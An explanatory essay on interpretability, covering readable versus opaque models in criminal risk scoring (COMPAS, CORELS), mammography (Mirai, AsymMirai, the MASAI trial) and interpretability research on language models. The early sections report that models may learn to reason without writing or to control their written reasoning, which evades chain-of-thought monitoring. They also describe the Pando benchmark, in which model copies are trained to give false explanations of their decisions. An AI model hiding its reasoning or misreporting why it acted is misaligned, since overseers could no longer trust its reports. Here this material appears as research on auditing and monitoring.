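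OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their first stage of training also reason better without writing, a link that developers will find hard to avoid. Some design changes also improve this ability. Later training by trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but it expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If so, that reasoning will become less useful as an explanation while people give models more consequential work.

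### Language models built to be readable

Rudin advised building a readable model for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining an opaque one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a version of this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, almost every unit in a block feeds every unit in the next step. The researchers trained small models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections to follow.

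In one task, a sparse model had to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One internal signal marked the presence of a quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double. Attention used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where it determined which closing mark the model produced. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of the sparse models that carried out the task were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

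The researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights were easier to read but worse at prediction. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. This is stronger evidence for an accuracy-explainability trade-off than anything in the pneumonia data, where the readable model matched the opaque ones. However, it reflects only one training method in 2025, and a more efficient method could reduce the computing power needed.

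The interpretability company Goodfire argued in late 2026 that ordinary models may need less rebuilding to be interpretable than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's case that individual units are "already clean". In the models Goodfire studied, removing 92% of the weakest unit activity raised the prediction error by only 2.9%, and most units had a single identifiable role. Automatically written descriptions of the units also predicted their behaviour. If this holds for the largest models, researchers could study the original units and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it does, because those companies keep their models' designs secret.

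### Reading the network or asking it

Internal methods are worth the effort only if they reveal something that people can't learn more easily by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy was trained to follow a hidden rule. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

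The researchers trained one group of copies to explain the real rule, a second to give only answers, and a third to give a confident explanation based entirely on the wrong facts. For each copy, they gave the language model GPT-5.1 ten cases with the copy's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one other method. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and another model used that rule to predict the copy's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

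| Information used | Copies with true explanations | Copies with no explanations | Copies with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the copy's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking for explanations worked best when they were true and was slightly worse than not asking when they were false. Relevance patching, a form of feature attribution that traces each fact's influence through the network, helped by about four to six points in every group. Its scores depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Several other internal methods mostly detected which facts were present, whether or not the copy used them. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

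A simple program with no access to the network scored 78.5% on the copies with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a vote among them. The program had the advantage of starting with the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real system seldom knows. Relevance patching was more useful with only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, when it improved predictions by about ten points for copies that gave false explanations or none.

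*Pando* does not fully test what an expert could do with an attribution graph. A language model read the graphs under a fixed procedure, whereas Anthropic's researchers spent hours on each one and ran experiments to check their ideas. The benchmark also limits questioning to ten random cases. An auditor who could choose the cases would change one fact at a time, much as Pomerleau did with roads, and might find the rule without examining the network's internals. Zhong and colleagues still consider the results concerning, since real systems are larger and their rules are rarely so simple. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on relevance patching, but after 78 experiments it had gained only one or two points.

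### What the interpretability teams now aim for

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers including Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered how a network does modular addition, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing specific safety problems and measuring whether a method helps to solve them.

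A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey does not present this as giving up on looking inside models. The team expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models improve, and reports that the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. That makes methods for inspecting internal activity more urgent, even if they give only partial answers.

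These two teams are among the best placed to produce the full explanations that the Lords committee wanted, but they now have more immediate goals. Anthropic wants to find out, after an incident, why a model misbehaved, including what it was representing internally when it acted. It also wants to detect misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

Newer tools suit these goals better than a complete map of a network would. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its computation by measuring how small changes at that point tend to affect what comes later. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a refined version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, such as Texas in the question about Dallas. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments a colleague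 shares at a lab meeting.

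## Predicting reoffending: does opacity buy accuracy?

Researchers would have less need to look inside a network if a model that people can read worked just as well. Much of the evidence on this question comes from American courts, where judges use a score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS is a black box because its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret, but there is no evidence that it is a deep network.

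### A secret formula

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents have ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Each defendant gets one score for violent crime and another for crime in general. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that more than a million people have been assessed since 1998.

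A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis appealed his sentence, arguing that the secrecy of the COMPAS risk algorithm violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court treated the algorithm as a protected trade secret and refused to let him see it (Chan, 2024). The court ruled unanimously in 2016 that judges could keep using the score, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). But it required reports to warn judges that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high-risk.

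The company's guide for practitioners does print a formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce. In slightly tidier notation, it is:

score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are subscales, each of which combines the answers to several questions.

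Rudin and colleagues compared the guide's description with real scores from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published. In the guide's formula, only the two age terms can lower a score, so the lowest score at each age should belong to people with a single arrest and no other risk factors. These lowest scores would fall along a straight line if the formula were right, but they followed a bent line. For the general score, the researchers estimated that each extra year of age lowers the score by 0.056 until about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

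*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company behind COMPAS replied that the printed formula was informal and that the model was logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, publishing the weights and transformations would make COMPAS readable. The company also said that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its logic. Defendants did not have that access. By 2020, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

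Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Rudin points out that each questionnaire has more than 130 answers, so if people mistyped 1% of answers, over half of all questionnaires would contain an error. This overstates the risk, because the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 answers, as Rudin and colleagues later acknowledged. At the same error rate, about 23% of defendants would have a mistake in an answer the score uses, and none of them could work out whether it had changed their score.

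### Two facts about each defendant

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with untrained people. They recruited 400 volunteers online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. The volunteers guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

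Dressel and Farid also trained simple models on the same kind of information, one using seven features and another using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The two-feature model was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel said in Route Fifty's *Study* (2018) that accuracy stayed at about 65% even with more data and more complex models.

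Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said the COMPAS risk score has six inputs, not 137, and that most of the questions are meant to identify a defendant's needs. The company is probably counting each subscale as one input. The correction is fair, but it makes COMPAS look even more like the simple models that matched its accuracy.

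equivant also suspected that the researchers had tested the two-feature model on the data used to build it, which can make a model look better than it is. That is a serious risk for a model with many parameters, but a linear model with two features has only three. The company's stronger point was that nobody had tested the small model on defendants from elsewhere.

The volunteers' success did not generalise. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted reoffending better than people did on three other datasets. Courts may therefore have good reason to use a statistical score, though not necessarily one whose workings are secret.

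### The CORELS rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for the best short list of rules for the same task. Their program, CORELS, minimises this total:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ, the penalty for each rule, set to 0.005, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. It had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of them and put them in order, and many more for longer lists. For each unfinished list, CORELS calculates the lowest total of error and penalties that any completed version could reach, and discards the list if it has already found one with a lower total. When the search ends, no list built from those conditions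 can have a lower total on the training data than the one CORELS returns.

The Broward County data covered 7,214 people whom officials had scored in 2013 and 2014 before trial. The researchers used the 6,907 complete records and counted people as reoffenders if they were charged with a new crime within two years. They trained on nine-tenths of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every record had served as a test case. In most of the ten rounds, CORELS produced this list or an equivalent one:

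1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists were right 66.5% of the time on the test records, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when medium and high scores counted as predictions of reoffending. The difference is about 35 people out of 6,907, well within the variation between rounds. CORELS was also tested on records it had not trained on, which addresses part of equivant's objection to the two-feature model.

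| Predictor | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, on average | A short description | 62% |
| COMPAS | Answers to its questionnaire and criminal records | 65.4% or 66.0%, depending on the study |
| Linear model | Seven features | 66.6% |
| Linear model | Age and previous convictions | 67% |
| CORELS rule list | Age, sex and prior offences | 66.5% |

Matching COMPAS shows only that secrecy did not improve accuracy. To test whether complexity would, Angelino and colleagues also compared CORELS with opaque methods such as random forests, which were no more accurate than the rule list. Rudin, one of the paper's authors, has long argued for readable models, but Dressel and Farid independently found the same limit on accuracy.

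At an accuracy of about 66%, about one prediction in three is still wrong. Among people who did not reoffend, the rule list also wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones, as ProPublica had found COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded offences, 4.4 compared with 2.6. Anyone can see from the list that its predictions depend on age and recorded offences, and can then argue about whether a court should use them.

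The researchers didn't recommend that courts adopt the list. It treats all errors as equally bad, whether a harmless person stays in jail or a dangerous one goes free. A court would have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin builds a general argument on cases like this one, starting from the premise that no explanation added afterwards can be completely faithful to an opaque model. The explanation may even use different features from the model. For example, the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" could reproduce many of a model's predictions even if the model used only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race in the data.

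Rudin believes ProPublica made this mistake. Its reporters fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores and concluded that black defendants received higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. They assumed that age had a straight-line effect. If the true effect is curved and black defendants are younger, this assumption can make part of the effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age curve and found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. But they can't confirm their estimate either, because only the company knows the COMPAS formula.

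A newer paper, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measures how much information is lost in explanations from SHAP, a widely used form of feature attribution. The researchers turned SHAP's output into one curve per feature, then added the curves up to try to reproduce the opaque models' predictions on new cases. The curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in those predictions. Some of the missing 20% comes from reducing explanations of individual cases to curves, which cannot show how features act in combination. An analyst who took the curves as a complete account of the model would still be wrong about a substantial part of its behaviour.

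Rudin argues that these gaps do practical harm in high-stakes decisions. A judge often knows things that are not in the database, such as the details of the crime. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so the judge has to allow for it separately, which is hard without knowing how many points the defendant has already received for age or past offences. With the rule list, the judge can see that the current crime played no part in the prediction.

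She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, though she has worked on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Interpretable models can take more expert time and computing power to build, but she thinks a flawed decision is worse. She concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones.

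The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If the trade-off is often a myth, developers should always look for a readable model first, but they may sometimes fail to find a good one. Rudin's own policy proposal allows for this, since it would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The House of Lords committee, by contrast, was willing to let regulators sacrifice accuracy for transparency.

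Somebody would have to search for the interpretable alternative, and a company selling an opaque model has little reason to search hard. Rudin's weaker proposal, that sellers must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, has the same problem. She notes that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they use for comparison. A regulator could reduce the problem by releasing the data and inviting outsiders to compete, as ProPublica in effect did when it published the Broward County records.

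### Many good models, some of them simple

Why should a three-rule list keep up with far more complex models? Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which she has studied more formally with Semenova and Parr. It is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best:

Rashomon set = all models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. She takes the similar performance of very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, as evidence that the set is often large.

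Noise makes the set larger. Suppose that chance reverses the recorded outcome for a share ρ of people, regardless of their features. A model that would otherwise have an error rate of *e* then has this one:

measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × *e*

Suppose a complex model has an error rate of 10% and a simple one has 15%. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their measured error rates become 34% and 36%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two, so a simple model that was clearly worse may now score almost as well. Reoffending is plausibly this noisy, since it depends on later events, such as finding a job, that no questionnaire given after an arrest can record.

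Noise also makes it harder to learn a complex model's extra detail from limited data. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound on the difference between training error and the error to expect on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a family of *M* models satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training cases. Counting each rule's possible predictions, 122 conditions can form about 28 million three-rule lists. With 6,907 cases and δ set to 5%, the bound adds 3.8 percentage points to the training error. For a family of 10¹⁰⁰ models, it adds 13 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and real differences are usually smaller, but a more complex model generally needs more data before its training accuracy can be trusted.

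The argument has two weaknesses. One is that errors in the records can hide a real difference between models. If the noise comes from chance events in people's lives, no model could have predicted them, and the measured difference is the real one. But if the noise comes from crimes the police never solved, the complex model in the example may be five points better at predicting actual crime but look only two points better in the available data.

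Models with nearly the same accuracy can make different predictions about the same person. In about three of its ten rounds, CORELS added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The lists with this rule would classify a 24-year-old with two priors as a likely reoffender, and the others would not. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either version. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find most sensible. But the 24-year-old has reason to demand that somebody defend the choice in public.

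### Gaps on other tables of data

Outside the courts, a readable pneumonia model matched opaque ones, and broader comparisons suggest that this is common but not universal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. The paper's own comparison covers 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It doesn't include opaque models, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

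In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, two readable methods were usually best at predicting numbers. These were Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as reoffending, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would be. A company that tried only one readable model could therefore report a large loss of accuracy that it would have avoided with another readable model. The paper also reports that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

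*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* includes four types of opaque model: random forests, gradient boosting (another way of combining decision trees), neural networks and support vector machines. The AUC of 0.917 is the average for all four. Only eight of the study's 13 real datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, which an AUC requires. These eight range from 270 to 5,404 cases and cover subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, spam and wine quality, but none concerns crime.

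| Model | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four types | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | 100 |
| Additive curves taken from SHAP explanations | 0.895 | 105 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

Suppose a court ranked 1,000 defendants by risk, and 400 of them later reoffended. Pairing each of those 400 with each of the other 600 gives 240,000 pairs. At these AUCs, the opaque models would put 19,920 pairs in the wrong order and the additive model 24,000, a difference of 4,080. The additive model would therefore make about a fifth more mistakes, which could matter in a hospital or a court. But this does not mean that 4,080 people would be treated differently, because each person belongs to hundreds of pairs and most changes in order would not move anyone across the line between low and high risk.

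Current tools for predicting crime are much further from perfect than either model in this example. The accepted standard for well-designed risk assessments, according to equivant, is an AUC of 0.70. At that level, 72,000 of the 240,000 pairs would be ranked in the wrong order. Better information about defendants could reduce that number far more than a gain of 0.017 in AUC would.

Averaging the four opaque types may understate how much accuracy opacity can add, since a developer would choose the best model for the task. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* attributes the remaining gap to the additive model's inability to represent combinations of features. Adding terms for pairs of features, as in the pneumonia GA2M, might close part of that gap.

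Adding up the curves from the SHAP explanations predicted outcomes slightly less well than an additive model trained directly on the data. The opaque models' extra accuracy came from the part that the curves left out. A user who relies on such curves to understand an opaque model therefore gets the more accurate prediction, but not an explanation of what made it more accurate.

### Why images, sound and text are different

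These results depend on tables whose columns are already meaningful. "Number of prior offences", for example, summarises years of events in one figure, and somebody chose to record it because it seemed relevant. When people have already selected and summarised the information, a model may need only a few rules to use it. Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters much more for raw data such as pixels and sound files.

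A single pixel has almost no meaning on its own. Rudin and Carlson do describe a readable model that works on pixels, a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its weights form a picture in which ink on the left and right counts towards a zero. But this works only while the digits stay in roughly the same place. If someone moved a one far enough to the left, its ink would count towards a zero. A model for ordinary photographs has to recognise an object wherever it appears, so it must construct its own features from the pixels, and deep networks are the leading method for doing that.

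Sound and text raise similar problems. The same word produces different sound waves when different people say it, and the meaning of a word in a sentence depends on the words around it. A rule list could check for the word "not", but it would also need a way to identify what was being denied. OpenAI's sparse language models showed that making a text model readable can require much more computing power, a far larger drawback than any in the Broward County data.

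Rudin describes partly readable networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were derived from. A user can see which comparisons the network actually used to reach its answer. But the way it measures similarity is also learned, so a user who disagrees that two throats look alike cannot read why they were matched, the way a defendant can read a rule about prior offences.

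## Reading mammograms: trial evidence in place of an explanation

The bird networks lost little accuracy when their designers made part of the computation readable. Accuracy fell more in a similar attempt that started from Mirai, a deep network that uses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next one to five years. Hospitals could use such predictions to screen high-risk women more often.

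Researchers trained Mirai on 210,819 screening examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai scored 0.76 to 0.81 on the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC, in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. But *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai "largely a black box" and says it isn't clear why the model appears to perform well.

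### How AsymMirai simplifies Mirai

A screening examination produces four images, one of each breast from above and one of each from the side. Mirai passes every image through the same 18-layer network, which turns it into a grid of learned features. A transformer then combines the four grids, predicts clinical risk factors and gives a separate risk for each of the next five years. The transformer can mix information from anywhere in the four images, so a score is hard to trace back to a particular piece of tissue.

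Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on public datasets with images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they supplied mirror images for the missing side, and it rated everyone as low risk. When they mirrored the images in complete examinations, Mirai again consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. It evidently relied on differences between the two breasts, which the researchers learned without examining its weights.

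They built AsymMirai around this finding. It keeps Mirai's 18-layer network but replaces the transformer with a direct comparison of left and right features at matching places. For each of the two views, it finds the window with the largest difference, an area covering 1/25 of the image, and then takes an average:

score = ½ × (largest difference seen from above + largest difference seen from the side)

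If the two differences were 0.7 and 0.4, the score would be 0.55, which the researchers class as high risk. The program can draw both windows on the mammogram as red boxes, which faithfully mark the places that set the score. The boxes don't show what differs there, because the features come from the same opaque network that Mirai uses. The project made only the last step readable, even though Rudin was a senior author.

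### What the simpler model lost and gained

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients from a collection at Emory University in Atlanta. Fewer patients had enough follow-up for the later years, and only 5,419 had enough for the five-year comparison.

| Cancer within | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
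| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The one-year figures are the least meaningful, because some of those cancers may already have been present and neither model is meant for diagnosis. A direct test found a statistically significant difference between the two models at every horizon. The researchers describe the models' performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but the direct test is more informative because both models scored the same women. The comparison may even have favoured AsymMirai, which was trained on other patients from the Emory collection, while Mirai was trained on data from Boston.

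Mirai's lead over older methods is not much larger than the 0.05 lost with AsymMirai. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study by Arasu and colleagues in which Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard model based on clinical risk factors. The two gaps were measured in different patients, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a hospital that chose AsymMirai for its readability might give up most of Mirai's advantage over the older model. This trade-off is real, unlike the one in the pneumonia data, but it comes from one simplified design, and a better one might lose less.

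In return, users get a partial check on individual predictions. AsymMirai rated a 60-year-old woman with breast implants as moderate risk because one image left out an implant, which made her breasts look different. It gave another woman a high score because of how she was positioned. A radiologist who saw the red box in the wrong place could discount either score. Mirai correctly gave the first woman a low score, but it also ranked the second above 84% of the other patients, and its output contains nothing that would reveal the mistake. Donnelly and colleagues did not test whether radiologists make better decisions when they see the boxes.

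The researchers also report an AUC of 0.92 for predicting cancer within three years in 183 patients for whom AsymMirai had picked nearly the same place at successive examinations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they found the cut-off for "nearly the same place" in the same data, and only five of the 549 women who met it (about 0.9%) developed cancer.

The correlation between AsymMirai's scores and Mirai's was about 0.7, so differences between the breasts, as AsymMirai measures them, account for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores. When the two models disagree, nobody can say what other information Mirai used.

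AsymMirai's readable last step also did not correct a fault in the network it shares with Mirai. Both models were less accurate for African American women, with three-year AUCs of 0.69 for Mirai and 0.63 for AsymMirai, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for white women. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the shared 18-layer network, whose training data included few African American patients. They found the gap by comparing results between groups, which works equally well on a black box.

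### The Swedish trial

A hospital that prefers the more accurate opaque system can look for evidence that using it helps patients. The largest test of this kind in the field so far is MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden of a different sort of software, which looks for cancers that are already present. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

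Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the groups.

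| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers with no more false alarms and reduced the radiologists' workload. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

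The trial aimed to show only that AI was no worse than standard practice. The researchers had decided beforehand that this would require ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met this condition.

The percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared in later years, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others might never have caused harm. That possibility is less worrying because the gain in detection was in invasive cancers, not in those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

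### What randomization can establish

None of these results depended on anyone knowing how Transpara reaches its scores. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, breast density, family history and everything else, including factors nobody recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the method of screening.

The pneumonia network lacked this kind of evidence, because nobody had observed what happened when doctors followed its advice. In MASAI, the software's output changed what the radiologists did, and the researchers counted the cancers that followed. If the software had led radiologists to miss tumours they would otherwise have noticed, those tumours would tend to appear as interval cancers.

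The trial tested a procedure that combined one version of the software, a rule for deciding how many radiologists read each examination, and Swedish radiologists who could overrule the software. The result doesn't automatically apply to a hospital that changes any of these. For example, a country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would be comparing AI with a different standard.

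Even a trial of this size can miss a fault that affects few women. Suppose 1% of women have an unusual feature that the software handles badly. Each group would contain about 530 of them, and at the control group's rate, about one would have an interval cancer. If the software doubled that rate, about two in its group would have one. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance, and the overall result would hardly change. Someone who could see what the software relied on might notice the problem sooner, as happened with the asthma rule.

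### London's case for accuracy over explanation

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute, said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that if prospective trials validate such models, there is every reason to bring them into the clinic, even if doctors have no idea why they work. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019).

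London argued that medicine itself often falls short of the standard of explanation that some people set for these systems. They hold that accuracy is not enough to justify trust, and that the system, or the expert who relies on it, must also show how a recommendation follows from knowledge of causes in the body and from the principles of medicine. But doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it relieved pain, before anyone knew how, and they kept using lithium because it steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, although how it does so is still uncertain.

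The argument extends beyond these two drugs. If medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, a convincing explanation may turn out to be false, and doctors who trust it may harm their patients. Careful testing can show that something works even when the theory behind it is missing or wrong. London therefore concluded that explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. Someone who insists on a less accurate system because it is explainable may be asking patients to accept more errors for the sake of a standard that other treatments don't have to meet.

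Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped create a forerunner of Mirai, told Undark that the black-box problem is "a myth", partly because doctors already use machines they don't understand, such as MRI scanners. But physicists and engineers understand MRI scanners, and most doctors lack only the training to do so. Lithium is a closer parallel to Mirai, because nobody fully understands the computation that Mirai has learned.

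The parallel with drugs has limits too. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a network's output depends on the scanner, how staff position the patient and the software version. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women and found a concordance index of 0.63, well below its early results. The index was 0.63 on images from Hologic machines, which also produced most of the Emory images, and 0.55 on images from another make. The intervals around these two figures overlap widely, so the machines may not be the cause of the difference.

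This strengthens the case for testing networks repeatedly more than the case for explaining them. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard Medical School, told Undark that his biggest concern was that nobody really knows how well the new models work. He wanted to know their rates of false positives and false negatives over time. London's argument supports opaque systems only when someone has validated their accuracy for a particular use, which excludes many now on sale.

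### Networks that read the wrong part of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) investigated whether such networks had learned anything about lungs. They trained each network on one of two datasets and tested it on both. The networks did well on new images from the dataset they had trained on and much worse on images from other hospitals.

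The networks had learned shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. One was the lettering that hospital staff place near the edge of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital and most of the others from a second, and each hospital uses its own style of letter, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. ALVINN made the same kind of error when it relied on roadside grass.

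To check which parts of an image mattered, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand and measured how far the network's output moved. Any edit might move the output a little, so they compared each one with many random edits:

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of random edits and *r* is the number that had a larger effect than the edit under test. If they made 99 random edits and none had a larger effect, *p* would be 0.01, which is good evidence that the network was using the edited part. Like the test with mirrored mammograms, this experiment changes the inputs, and it works whether or not anyone can interpret the network.

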